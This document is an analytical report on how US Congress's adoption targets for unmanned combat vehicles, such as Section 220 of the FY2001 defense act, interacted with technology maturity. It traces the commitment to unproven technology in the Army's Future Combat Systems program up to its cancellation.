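# Deployment targets and premature reliance on autonomous systems

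## What adoption targets measure and what makes autonomy immature

An adoption target is a share, number or rate of use of a technology that an institution aims to reach, usually by a set date. Legislatures, ministries and companies set these targets when they think the people under them are adopting something new too slowly. Autonomous systems are machines and programs that can carry out a task without a person directing each step. Institutions have set targets for them since at least 2000, when the US Congress gave the armed forces the goal of having a third of certain combat aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of certain ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

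Section 220 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 106–398*, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, sets the goal. Congress asked for demonstration schedules and for cost estimates out to 2030, but it set no condition about reliability. The closest it came was in the definitions, which required that operators be able to deploy, re-task, recover and redeploy the machine, and that the aircraft be able to get through working air defenses. A machine that could do this counted toward the goal however often it broke down, so an army whose robot vehicles stalled frequently could still have reported success.

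An adoption target could lead a military to buy autonomous systems, issue them to troops and come to depend on them before anyone has shown that they work. This risk depends a good deal on what the target counts and what happens to the people who miss it.

### Kinds of target

The target in Section 220 is a share of a fleet. Other targets measure the number of units delivered by a date, the rate of use (such as the proportion of staff who open an AI tool each week), or funding. In the same act, for example, Congress gave its opinion that research on high-energy lasers should receive at least 4.5 percent of the Defense Department's science and technology budget by fiscal year 2004.

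Targets also differ in how binding they are. The laser figure is a very weak target, since Congress only said that the Secretary of Defense should set such a goal. A reporting duty makes such a goal harder to ignore. Section 220 included one, requiring the Secretary to send Congress a report by January 31, 2001 that included each military department's plans for buying unmanned craft.

A preference rule instead shifts the burden of proof. In 2006 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that any program to develop a new manned system should first need certification that an unmanned one could not meet the requirements, according to *Senators Love Robots* (2006), an article on Military.com. The proposal set no numerical target or date. It might still have affected the manager of a single program more than a fleet-wide share ten years off, because the manager would have had to provide the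 certification or find someone who would.

A quota is an adoption target that binds someone and carries a consequence if it is missed, such as a lost budget or a lost job, though people often use the word for any numerical goal. Section 220 was not a quota in the strict sense because it contains no penalty. The legislators who set the goal could still press the services to meet it, since they also vote on the services' funding every year.

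Goodhart's law is a standard warning about using counts in this way. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply, each choosing the measure that had so far tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical pattern is liable to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The original paper, which Goodhart reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), is about Britain's troubled experience with one new monetary policy. The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be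 a good measure, was written by Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a broader rule, now called Campbell's law. He held that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to measure. Where cities judged police forces by the share of crimes they solved, some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved them. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their target was set in tons and the smallest when it was set in number of nails. Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal.

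When commanders can choose whether to buy unmanned vehicles, the number in service is decent evidence that the vehicles are useful. Once a legislature fixes the number, the count can rise just because commanders have to meet the target. Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may ignore gaming that they see. Both laws predict that the count will no longer show whether the machines are any good, though they don't predict that the machines will be bad.

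### Unmanned is not the same as autonomous

"Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. A person drives a remotely controlled vehicle from elsewhere over a radio link. A semi-autonomous vehicle does part of the task alone, such as holding a course or following the truck in front, while a person decides the rest. An autonomous vehicle does the whole task once someone has started it. Section 220 counted all of these equally toward the one-third target, so in principle the services could have met it without any autonomy.

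The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) accordingly gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. The directive also applies to autonomous functions on platforms with people aboard, so a crewed warship whose guns fire on incoming missiles automatically may have more autonomy than a drone that a pilot flies by joystick. Usage is looser outside the directive, and the Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the narrower terms.

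Remotely controlled and autonomous machines fail in different ways. The driver of a remotely controlled truck can see a fallen tree on a screen and steer around it; the weak point is the radio link. An autonomous truck's software has to recognize the tree, the ditch beside it and the soldier waving the truck down. Showing that it can do so takes far more testing, across far more kinds of ground and weather. A target that counts both kinds together therefore gives a service with a deadline a reason to choose remote control. That is arguably reassuring, because the service can meet the target without relying on the least proven technology.

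### Readiness and reliability

Engineers use technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 that began at NASA, to describe how mature a technology is. Levels 1 to 3 run from a basic principle to a proof of concept in the laboratory. At level 4 the components work together in the laboratory, and at level 5 they work together in more realistic surroundings. At level 6 engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, one that reproduces the important stresses of real use. At level 7 they have demonstrated it in an operational environment, meaning the real setting or something very close to it. At level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has carried out real missions.

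Technology is immature if it has not yet been shown to work as needed in the conditions of its intended use. A self-driving supply truck at TRL 6 might have followed a lead vehicle around a proving ground, over slopes and through dust that engineers had set up. At TRL 7, it would have done so in a working convoy, on ordinary roads and in whatever weather occurred. By this definition, the truck at TRL 6 is still immature, even if it performed well on the proving ground.

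Even a high level on the scale gives little information about reliability, which is the probability that a system completes its task without failure under stated conditions. The scale records that a system has done something, but not how often it will do it again. A truck that fails on one trip in three will get through a single demonstration two times out of three, and observers who see it succeed can't distinguish it from a truck that fails on one trip in three hundred. The demonstration also makes the truck look more reliable than it is if the developer has picked the route and has engineers standing by.

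Congress did ask for realism in section 221 of the same act, which ordered a demonstration of the Global Hawk surveillance drone in a counter-drug scenario designed to replicate the conditions of that mission. The Secretary of Defense then had to report on technical feasibility. This was a sensible request, but one demonstration could show at most that the aircraft was able to do the job. The 2023 directive goes further than either section because, according to the Department of Defense, it requires a weapon system to have demonstrated qualities including reliability and effectiveness "under realistic conditions", and section 220 has no equivalent requirement.

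### Who tests and who audits

Normally, a contractor develops a technology and builds prototypes, which the developers test. A factory then makes a small first batch, which typical users try out in realistic conditions. This step is called operational testing. If the results are good enough, senior officials approve full production and units in the field receive the system. A maturity gate is a point in this sequence that a program may pass only with evidence that its technology works. Concurrency means overlapping the stages, so that the buyer is paying for production machines while testers are still finding faults. This saves time if the design holds up, but otherwise leaves the buyer with a stock of machines that need rebuilding.

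The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does not answer to the officials who buy weapons. The Director's office oversees the testing of major programs and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress gave the Director's judgment weight in Section 219 of the 2000 act, which allowed the cap on development costs for the F-22, a crewed fighter, to rise by up to 1.5 percent if the Director determined that adequate testing required it. Section 220, which sets the goal for unmanned systems, does not mention the Director.

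The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress but does not test weapons itself. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Defense Department's most expensive programs and draws on program documents, a questionnaire sent to 72 programs, and interviews with officials. GAO can recommend that Congress withhold money, but it cannot stop a program.

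In the same assessment, GAO criticizes the department for a linear approach in which officials fix every requirement at the outset. It prefers the practice of leading companies, which field a "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough capability to be worth having, and then improve it in cycles. This method includes delivering an unfinished product early, but GAO wants the first version to use mature technologies while immature ones are developed separately until they are ready.

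### Commitment, fielding and reliance

People who say that an institution "adopted too early" may mean different things. Premature commitment is tying money, schedules or production to a technology before it is mature. Premature fielding is giving a system to its users before it has been shown to be reliable. Premature reliance is depending on a system for results, without adequate checking or fallback, before it has been shown to be reliable. A fallback is whatever can do the task if the system fails, such as people, older equipment or a paper procedure.

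The military can commit to a system without ever fielding it. Future Combat Systems was an Army program for a networked family of manned and unmanned vehicles, aircraft and sensors. GAO warned in *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) that the program would ask Congress for its first production money for the core systems in February 2010, before most prototypes had arrived, and that requests would pass $50 billion by the production decision in 2013. The Pentagon cancelled the program later in 2009, after committing a great deal of money to vehicles that no unit ever used in battle.

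A unit can also field a system without relying on it. Suppose a brigade receives a dozen delivery robots that get stuck in mud, so the sergeants park them and keep sending trucks. The brigade has wasted money, but nobody goes without ammunition because it kept its trucks running as a fallback.

The reverse case is probably the easiest to miss. A ministry tests a translation program for skimming foreign newspapers, finds it good enough and gives it to the staff. A year later, the staff are using it on draft treaties and no translator checks the output. The ministry did not field the program too early, since it had tested it for its intended use, but the staff later came to rely on it prematurely without anyone deciding that they should.

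Which of these outcomes a target hurries depends on what it counts, because the count decides which shortcuts will meet it.

| What the target counts | A way to meet it without a reliable system | What it mainly hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Sign contracts early | Commitment |
| Units delivered | Accept units that have not finished testing | Fielding |
| Share of a fleet | Accept untested units, or retire crewed ones so that the share rises | Fielding |
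| Rate of use | Get staff to use the tool on tasks it does not suit | Reliance |

A target set in money or deliveries leads to premature reliance only if several events follow. The target changes a plan, and the plan sets a date. As the date approaches, managers shorten or skip the tests that would have produced evidence. The institution fields the system anyway, and its users come to depend on it, often because the old equipment has gone or the people who knew the old method have left.

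Any of these links can break, and recent experience suggests that the one between the date and the evidence often does. The Defense Department has a fast route for prototypes and early fielding, called the middle tier of acquisition, which programs are supposed to complete within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. It mostly describes programs reaching the end of the route with nothing fit to field, so the premature commitment ended in late fielding rather than in troops receiving unfinished weapons. A date seems more likely to hold when the units are cheap and an official can hand them over one at a time, whatever their state, than when a large system will not run until every part of it works.

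Legislators who set an adoption target and generals who rush a program may both be reacting to the same war or rival, in which case the rush would have happened without the target. Showing that the target caused the rush requires more specific evidence, such as a record of managers changing a plan to meet it or a comparison with similar programs that had no target.

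## How Congress set a one-third goal for unmanned combat vehicles

The one-third goal began with John Warner, a Virginia Republican and former Navy Secretary who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that Warner raised an early version with Defense Secretary William Cohen at a budget hearing, saying unmanned systems should replace a third of the military's tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles within ten years. By March 2000 he had narrowed the aircraft goal to planes that strike deep inside enemy territory and set a 2015 deadline for the ground vehicles.

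### Warner's case and the replies

Warner mainly wanted to avoid American casualties. In an interview in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare*, he cited almost half a million American dead in the Second World War, over 35,000 in Korea, more than 50,000 in Vietnam and no combat deaths in Kosovo. He concluded that the country would never again accept losses on the scale of the earlier wars, so machines should take over the most dangerous missions. This is a better argument for robot ground vehicles than for robot bombers, because crewed aircraft did most of the bombing in Kosovo without an American combat death, although an enemy with stronger air defenses might have killed some of their crews.

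Warner also thought advanced equipment would help recruitment, because young people would join to learn technical skills and some would stay for a full career. But he said the military's worst problem was that people with those skills kept leaving for better-paid civilian jobs. Training more of them wouldn't obviously fix that.

His remaining reason was that the services resist technology from outside. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, had told him that the Air Force resisted stealth aircraft simply because the idea belonged to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research. Other evidence of such resistance comes from 1996, when the House Armed Services Committee supported legislation to arm the Predator and Hunter drones and the Defense Department opposed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned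 Aerial Systems* (2012). The Predator later flew armed missions in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Such resistance is probably the best justification for a target, because it suggests that the services would have bought too few unmanned systems if Congress had left them alone. In *U-Turn* (2011), Peter Singer, a defense analyst then at the Brookings Institution, similarly argues that armies judge a new machine by its first models and can wait too long for proof. The American generals who preferred horses to tanks in 1939, for example, were right that horses were more reliable but wrong about the next war. However, Singer warns against change for its own sake, and his remedies are protected research budgets, new doctrine and experiments, none of which requires a fixed share of a fleet to be unmanned by a fixed date.

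Warner seems to have picked the number partly to get attention. Every now and then, he said, somebody like him had to take out a shotgun "and fire it into the heavens". He conceded that the dates were "a challenge". He also doubted that anyone could convert the planes and armored vehicles already in service, so designers would have to start from scratch. *Senators Love Robots* claimed in 2006 that nobody had expected it to happen.

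The people who would have to build and buy the vehicles were encouraging in public. Paul Hoeper, the Army's assistant secretary in charge of buying weapons, called the plan "a great idea" because a vehicle with no crew could carry tons less armor and reach a distant war sooner. He said developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem, but he expected tactics to be difficult. He cited Civil War generals, who had accurate rifled cannon, observation balloons and the telegraph but failed to combine them and rolled the guns up to the front line as Napoleon had.

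Philip Condit, the chief executive of Boeing, likewise said that it would not be difficult to develop and test unmanned bombers and tanks. He worried more about paying for production, because three new crewed fighters would need funding at the same time. He also asked whether an unmanned vehicle could tell targets apart as well as a person, and thought that answering this would take careful investigation and testing.

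Both men had reasons to be optimistic. The Army's leaders were trying to make their force lighter, and Boeing was already developing an unmanned combat aircraft. Both were most confident about the technology, which a maturity gate would have checked, but neither offered test results in the interview. The Air Force needed more reassurance. Warner's staff director, Les Brownlee, told its leaders that the aim was not to push pilots out of the cockpit. One idea was to put a second crew member in the F-22 fighter to control an unmanned plane flying alongside.

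### What Congress enacted

Congress wrote the goal into section 220 of Public Law 106–398, the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000). The House approved the final bill by 382 votes to 31 and the Senate by 90 to 3, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). Those votes are weak evidence of support for unmanned vehicles, because the same bill raised military pay and expanded health care for retirees.

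Subsection (a) makes it "a goal of the Armed Forces to achieve the fielding" of enough unmanned, remotely controlled technology that one third of deep strike aircraft and one third of ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by the two deadlines. This wording is milder than that of the May press release from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000), which said the committee had directed the department to "aggressively develop and field" unmanned combat systems. Because Congress chose the word "fielding", a service could make progress only by putting machines into its force, not by signing contracts or using the machines often once they arrived.

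Subsection (b) covers the report to Congress. For each demonstration program that a service ran jointly with DARPA, the Secretary of Defense had to give a schedule and the funding it needed. For the services' buying plans, the instructions differed:

- The Army had to show how it would move from its existing plan for the Future Combat System to one capable of meeting the 2015 goal. It also had to plan changes to its agreement with DARPA so that the program included more unmanned technology.
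- The Navy had to plan an unmanned combat aircraft for carriers, sharing as much as possible with the Air Force's design, and to study adding 10 to 20 of them to the deep strike fleet.
- The Air Force had to give a schedule for evaluating its demonstrations and the "earliest possible transition" to full development and procurement. It also had to compare its planned fleet with one that would meet the 2010 goal.

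The Army's instructions are fairly direct evidence that Congress meant the goal to change a particular program. They don't prove that the Army acted because of the goal, since its leaders were already saying that a crash program for unmanned vehicles suited their plans.

Subsection (c) reserved $100 million of DARPA's budget for the joint demonstration programs. Warner had hoped for $200 million to $300 million, and his committee added $246.3 million in May. By October the figure for unmanned combat vehicles was $146.0 million, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate and House Complete Conference on National Defense Authorization Bill* (2000). The reserved $100 million was about a quarter of one percent of the $38.9 billion the bill authorized for research, development and testing. It paid for demonstrations and left the cost of production, which Condit had described as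 the hard part, to later Congresses.

The definitions in subsection (d) make the goal much narrower than it sounds. "Operational ground combat vehicles" means only those that the Army acquired through the Future Combat System program to equip its planned future force. The thousands of tanks and armored carriers that the Army already owned did not count. The goal therefore depended on one program that was still at an early stage, and it would cover no vehicles if that program failed. The Pentagon cancelled the program in 2009.

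The goal's narrow scope also limited the danger. Since the old tanks didn't count, the Army couldn't get closer to the goal by scrapping them, and it could fall back on them if the new vehicles disappointed.

The "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" means the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for fiscal year 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned combat aircraft able to penetrate working air defenses. The Predator and the other drones that the services bought in quantity were not designed to do this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department's stock of unmanned aircraft grew from 167 in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010. Wartime demand drove this growth, but it was in kinds of drones that the goal did not cover. The Navy's two unmanned combat aircraft were for demonstration only.

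### The arithmetic of one third

Whether the Air Force met a goal stated as a share depended on the number of crewed aircraft as well as unmanned ones. If a fleet has M crewed aircraft and U unmanned aircraft, the unmanned share is U/(M + U). For this share to be at least one third, 3U must be at least M + U, so U must be at least M/2. The Air Force therefore needed at least one unmanned aircraft for every two crewed ones.

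The minimum of 30 unmanned aircraft is therefore enough only if M is 60 or less. Congress did not state the size of the planned fleet in section 220, but production totals give an upper limit. Northrop built 21 B-2s and Lockheed built 59 production F-117s, so M could hardly exceed 80. The Air Force had already lost several F-117s, one over Serbia and the others in crashes, so a figure in the mid-70s is more likely if it planned to keep the remaining aircraft.

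| Crewed aircraft (M) | Unmanned aircraft needed for one third | Unmanned share with only 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (B-2s alone) | 11 | 59% |
| 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 75 | 38 | 29% |
| 80 | 40 | 27% |

On these figures, the real requirement was probably in the high thirties, about a quarter more than the minimum Congress specified. If the 10 to 20 carrier aircraft in the Navy's study had also counted, the total would have reached 40 to 50, enough for any plausible value of M.

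Under the formula, retiring two crewed aircraft does as much to meet the one-third goal as buying one drone, so an air force that was behind schedule might have been tempted to retire F-117s. The statute made this less attractive because it defined the crewed fleet as the one "currently planned" for 2010, which most naturally means the plan as it stood in October 2000. On that reading, retiring an F-117 in 2008 would not change the plan, so M would stay the same.

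A service lawyer could have argued for a looser reading, in which the plan meant whichever one was current when the aircraft were counted. Even then, the definition set a minimum of 30 unmanned aircraft. If the Air Force had retired every F-117, one third of the remaining fleet would have been only 11, but the minimum would still have applied. Retirement could therefore have lowered the requirement by about eight aircraft, but it could not have met the goal by itself. The question had some practical relevance, since Congress later limited the retirement of F-117s during fiscal year 2007.

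The goal for ground vehicles set no minimum number of vehicles. Suppose the Army planned to buy 300 crewed vehicles and 100 unmanned ones through the Future Combat System, so that a quarter were unmanned. It could reach one third by adding 50 unmanned vehicles, or simply by cutting 100 crewed ones. Congress also set no minimum size or cost, so a small scouting robot might have counted as much as a robot tank if it qualified as a combat vehicle.

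### A fighter that had to show its maturity

In section 212 of the same act, Congress took a very different approach to a crewed aircraft, the Joint Strike Fighter, which became the F-35. The program was about to move from demonstration into engineering and manufacturing development, the phase in which a contractor turns a demonstrated concept into a design that a factory can build. Congress required the Secretary of Defense to report by December 15, 2000 on the criteria for leaving the demonstration phase. The Pentagon could not approve the move until the Secretary certified to Congress that the program had met those criteria, that its key technologies were mature enough and that the short take-off, vertical-landing variant had flown for at least 20 hours.

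In line with this maturity gate, the Senate Armed Services Committee had removed the fighter's full-development funding for 2001 and significantly increased funding for its demonstration phase.

The two sections treat the same step in a program's life in opposite ways. Congress held back full development of the fighter until the Secretary could vouch for the technology, but it asked for the earliest possible date for the Air Force's unmanned combat aircraft. The Air Force had to schedule an evaluation of its demonstrations, but section 220 contains no rule for what should happen if the results were bad.

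Section 212 set a lenient test. The Secretary set the exit criteria and then certified that the program had met them, and Congress let the Secretary judge how much maturity was "sufficient". Twenty hours in the air is also very little evidence of reliability. An aircraft that breaks down every seven hours on average has about a one in twenty chance of flying twenty hours without a fault, and section 212 didn't require the hours to be free of faults. The section could still stop the program if the vertical-landing design would not fly or if the Secretary was unwilling to sign the certification.

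Congress attached similar conditions to other purchases that year. It held back most spending on anthrax vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration had approved the manufacturer. The Army had to do more comparative testing of armored vehicles before equipping a third medium-weight brigade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY2001* (2001). The closest parallel to the one-third goal is the Navy's new computer network. The Navy could not contract for more than 15 percent of the planned workstations until the first phase had been reviewed and certified to work, as the Senate Armed Services Committee explained. Congress again set a percentage, but this time as a limit on purchases until there was evidence that the system worked.

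Legislators in 2000 clearly knew how to ask for proof, but they did not ask for it in section 220. The omission was reasonable in part, because the unmanned programs were still research projects, while the fighter was close to an expensive decision, and a strict test can end a project that needs a few more years. But Congress also set the years by which the services should have fielded the machines, and it could have required evidence at that later point without slowing the demonstrations.

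### The preference for unmanned systems

Six years later Congress enacted a version of the Senate committee's proposed preference rule. Section 941 of the *John Warner National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2007* (2006) required the Secretary of Defense to write a department-wide policy on unmanned systems. The policy had to include a preference for unmanned systems and require certification that an unmanned system was "incapable of meeting program requirements" before a program developed a crewed one.

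The final text is slightly weaker than the Senate committee's version. The committee's version said the policy "shall include" the preference, while the enacted version says it "shall include or address" it, so a reluctant Secretary could perhaps have discussed the preference and declined to adopt it. Congress also dropped the word "joint", which extended the preference from systems shared by several services to all unmanned systems.

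The Secretary had 120 days to deliver the policy, with schedules for replacing crewed systems in the missions it identified and an assessment of progress toward the one-third goals. Congress also asked for programs to address technical, operational and production problems, which suggests it knew the technology had gaps. But as in section 220, it did not tell the department to wait until those programs had succeeded.

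Section 212 and section 941 both rely on certification, but they place the burden of proof on opposite sides. The fighter's supporters had to show that their technology was ready, while under the 2006 rule a manager who wanted a crewed vehicle had to show that an unmanned one could not work. That is hard to show for a technology that nobody has tested properly. For example, an unmanned scout vehicle that finishes half of its trips on a proving ground is immature, but an honest manager might hesitate to certify that it is incapable, because a few years of work might fix it.

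The outcome would depend largely on how the Army wrote the requirements. If the Army required the vehicle to finish 95 of 100 trips by a certain year, the manager could cite the test record and sign. If it listed only speed, range and payload, an unreliable unmanned vehicle might still meet the requirements. A preference rule is therefore safer than a share in that officials can build reliability into the requirements, but riskier in that it applies to each new program separately and has no end date.

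By 2011 the Pentagon was asking Congress to remove the law's preference for unmanned systems because it "potentially imposes cost and schedule burdens", according to Inside Defense's *DOD Asks Congress To Rethink Law's Preference For Unmanned Systems* (2011). A separate Inside Defense article described a Pentagon proposal to let either crewed or unmanned systems fill a need and to end the certification. Officials evidently still saw the rule as a constraint more than four years after it passed.

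The stated complaint was about cost and delay, and it doesn't show that the rule had pushed unreliable machines on anyone. In April 2011, Singer found no unmanned system among the Pentagon's 25 costliest acquisition programs, which suggests that the rule had changed little. This is only a rough test, because programs of that size take many years and the preference applied only to new ones. Singer also found that military leaders now talked about embracing unmanned systems. Singer thought money was the bigger obstacle, because established crewed programs had more supporters in the services and in Congress.

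## How Future Combat Systems committed to unproven technology

Future Combat Systems was the only program that counted toward Congress's goal for ground vehicles, but the Army wanted it to do much more than supply robots. The Army's tank units took too long to reach a distant war and its light units lacked firepower, so it wanted new brigades that could deploy fast and still fight tanks.

The original plan had 18 systems, including eight types of crewed vehicle, four classes of drone, several ground robots, sensors that soldiers could leave on the battlefield, and missiles that fired from a box. A radio network would connect all of them. The first 15 brigades would make up about a third of the active Army, a figure unrelated to Congress's one-third goal.

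The crewed vehicles had to be light enough to fly in a C-130, a mid-sized transport plane, yet protect their crews as well as a heavy tank. Armor alone could not meet both requirements, so crews would use the network to find the enemy and shoot first, and each vehicle would carry an active protection system to destroy incoming rockets in flight.

In April 2004, GAO told a House subcommittee that the Army had allowed five and a half years between the start of development and the production decision, less time than the military had needed for a single major weapon. In that time, contractors had to mature at least 53 critical technologies, write 34 million lines of software and coordinate their work with as many as 157 other programs. An internal study had already found that the network would need ten times the available radio bandwidth.

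### From approval to cancellation

In May 2003 the Pentagon let the program enter system development, the phase for turning proven technologies into a product, although the Army had not yet settled what each vehicle needed to do. In July 2004 the Army added four years to the schedule, restored four systems it had left unfunded and decided to give existing brigades finished pieces early. The date for the first operational unit slipped from 2010 to 2015. In early 2007 the Army cut the program to 14 systems to save money.

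Congress had ordered the Pentagon to review the program and decide whether to continue, restructure or end it. The Pentagon scheduled the review for July 2009, but in April Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the crewed vehicles, arguing that their design did not reflect what the Army had learned from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon ended the whole program in June.

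The table shows how mature the technology was each year and how much the Army had spent by then. Most of the ratings and all of the spending shares come from GAO's March 2009 report, its last before the cancellation. The 2005 count comes from GAO's March 2006 report.

| Year | Critical technologies at TRL 6 or above | Army's cost estimate (billions) | Development money spent by end of fiscal year |
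|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 of 52 | $92 | 1% |
| 2004 | no count | $92 | 6% |
| 2005 | 18 of 49 | at least $108 | 17% |
| 2006 | 35 of 46 | $161 | 27% |
| 2007 | 32 of 44 | $164 | 39% |
| 2008 | no count | $161 | 51% |
| 2009 | 40 of 44 | $159 | 61% |

The ratings, which show the technology nearly caught up by 2009, overstate the program's progress. An independent team made the 2005 ratings and expected 22 technologies to reach TRL 6 by 2006. The program office then rated its own technologies and counted 35 at that level. Some had jumped from TRL 4 to TRL 6 in a year. GAO reported that one of these was the ducted fan that lifted the smallest drone. Army leaders accepted the fan as mature after a single demonstration, which was weak evidence of its reliability.

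The Army also stopped rating some technologies, so the total fell from 52 to 44. If those eight had stayed on the list below TRL 6, the share at TRL 6 in 2009 would have been 77 percent instead of 91 percent. One of the eight was rapid assessment of battle damage, which a 2005 review had listed among the technical risks.

Independent reviewers had yet to confirm 13 of the 40 technologies reported to meet the minimum in January 2009. The other four technologies were still below it after at least six years of development. Three were for the network and battle command, and two of those had slipped from TRL 6 to TRL 5 since 2007. The fourth was an engine for a small drone.

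TRL 6 was the minimum that Defense Department policy accepted before development began. The policy preferred TRL 7, and GAO held that successful programs reach that level before starting development. Only three of the 44 technologies had reached TRL 7 by 2009. The Army had therefore spent about 60 percent of its development money to reach roughly the point where a program should start under the department's policy.

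The cost estimates are not directly comparable, because the 2005 figure in GAO's testimony is in 2005 dollars, while the others allow for inflation over the life of the program. Part of the increase to $161 billion came from the longer schedule and the restored systems, so it was not all overrun. But in 2008 GAO pointed out that nearly the same estimate now covered 14 systems instead of 18. The Defense Secretary's cost analysts put the total between $203 billion and $234 billion.

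GAO's data on major weapon programs suggests that the early start made such growth likely. Development costs rose by an average of 4.8 percent in programs that started with mature technologies and 34.9 percent in those that did not. This comparison probably overstates the effect of starting early, because the most ambitious programs are more likely both to start with immature technology and to run over budget. I doubt ambition explains the whole gap, given its size, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

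### Irreversible momentum

Army officials told GAO that 2010 was an ambitious date and that the program had not really been ready for development when the Pentagon approved it. They believed the program had to start early to create "irreversible momentum", which Army leaders thought they needed to change the Army's culture. Their account is strong evidence of the Army's motive, because officials had little to gain from exaggerating how unready their own program was.

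An early start creates momentum partly by releasing money. The program's research budget rose from $157 million in fiscal year 2003 to $1.7 billion in the year after approval, which gave more contractors and members of Congress a reason to keep it going. The program also became harder to give up because the alternatives got weaker. The Army expected it to take almost all of the money for buying ground combat vehicles after 2008, and later proposed deferring upgrades to its existing Abrams tanks and Bradley infantry carriers to pay for the new vehicles.

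In 2006 GAO warned that the Pentagon was judging Future Combat Systems by milestones the program had set for itself. If managers adjust these milestones whenever a technology is late, the program always looks roughly on track, and an unfavorable verdict becomes more awkward as spending grows. The Pentagon had ordered a full review for November 2004 to make up for the premature approval, but never held it.

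Budget timing added to the pressure, because Congress has to vote on money long before the tests it pays for. The Army planned to request $678 million for production in early 2010, $2.2 billion in 2011 and $5.7 billion in 2012. The first large test of the network with troops would take place later in 2012, after the largest request. GAO noted that Congress would have to commit to production without knowing whether the network worked. The Army had tested it with only 30 radios, while a full brigade might need 5,000, and networks of this kind slow down as radios are added.

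The Army had also planned how to keep its date if some systems were not ready. Its acquisition strategy, as GAO described it in 2004, allowed production to go ahead with existing equipment in their place, so that the Army could still declare the first unit operational. This was a sensible fallback for the soldiers, who would at least have had equipment that worked. But it meant that the Army could declare the new force operational in 2010 even if much of it was missing.

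Gates could still stop the program in 2009. Over 90 percent of the total investment had not yet been spent, and most of that was for production, so stopping would save far more than the Army had already lost. A program seems to become hard to stop when factories are running and units are waiting for deliveries, and Future Combat Systems had barely reached that stage.

### The ground robots

The 2009 design included four ground robots. Two were versions of a vehicle called the MULE, one to carry supplies and one to clear mines. The others were a light armed robot and a small scouting robot. There were also eight types of crewed vehicle, so a third of the twelve designs were unmanned. This may be a coincidence, because Congress had set its goal for the number of vehicles, and a brigade could have had many more of one design than another.

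*Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a 2002 report by a National Research Council committee, identified machine perception as a central obstacle to building robots that could drive themselves across a battlefield. Such a robot has to use camera images and laser measurements to tell tall grass from the rock behind it, at speed and in dust or darkness.

The Army's answer was the Autonomous Navigation System, a set of sensors and computers that would let the larger robots navigate on their own. The Army's list of critical technologies, which GAO reproduced in 2009, had 54 entries, including water purification and casualty care, but none for autonomous navigation. The Army could therefore have brought every technology on the list to TRL 6 without showing that a robot could drive itself down a road.

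The review planned for 2009 would not have closed this gap. The Pentagon's criteria required the Army to have built demonstrators of the navigation system and the ground robots. They did not specify how far a robot should drive without help or how often it could get stuck, so officials could have approved this part of the review just by confirming that the demonstrators existed.

The robots also had more ordinary problems:

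- The small robot had to run for six hours between battery changes, in temperatures from 25 degrees below zero to 120 degrees. It could not do so at any temperature, and managed 5.4 hours at best. In storage at 60 below zero its lubricant broke down and its battery became useless, so the Army planned to take the batteries out and store them separately.
- The MULE was too heavy at its design review in December 2007, and the Army took ten months to settle the matter.
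- Remote operators needed the network to control the robots' sensors and weapons. A slow connection would make it harder for them to aim.

The program's managers recognized that soldiers might not trust an armed robot. In 2007 GAO listed as one of the program's risks that commanders might severely restrict the use of a weapon on a moving robot if soldiers lacked confidence in its aim. Such restrictions would have wasted money, but they would also have prevented premature reliance.

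The Army continued to develop the navigation system for the armed robot after the rest of the program ended in 2009, then cancelled both in 2011. The underlying problem needed more time than any version of the schedule allowed.

### How the Army and the Pentagon replied

The Army thought GAO was too averse to risk. It told GAO in 2006 that it was maturing technologies "just in time", because any it froze at the start would be obsolete by the time the vehicles arrived. This is a reasonable worry for a long project, especially one that depends on radios and computers, since electronics chosen in 2003 might have been outdated by 2015.

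But the approach only works if technologies mature on time, and the Army's forecasts were poor. In 2003 it expected 87 percent of the critical technologies to reach TRL 6 by 2005, but the independent team found that 37 percent had done so. Lightweight armor was due in 2003 and slipped by five years. Designers cannot settle a vehicle's engine or suspension until they know how much its armor will weigh, so a delay in one technology delays others.

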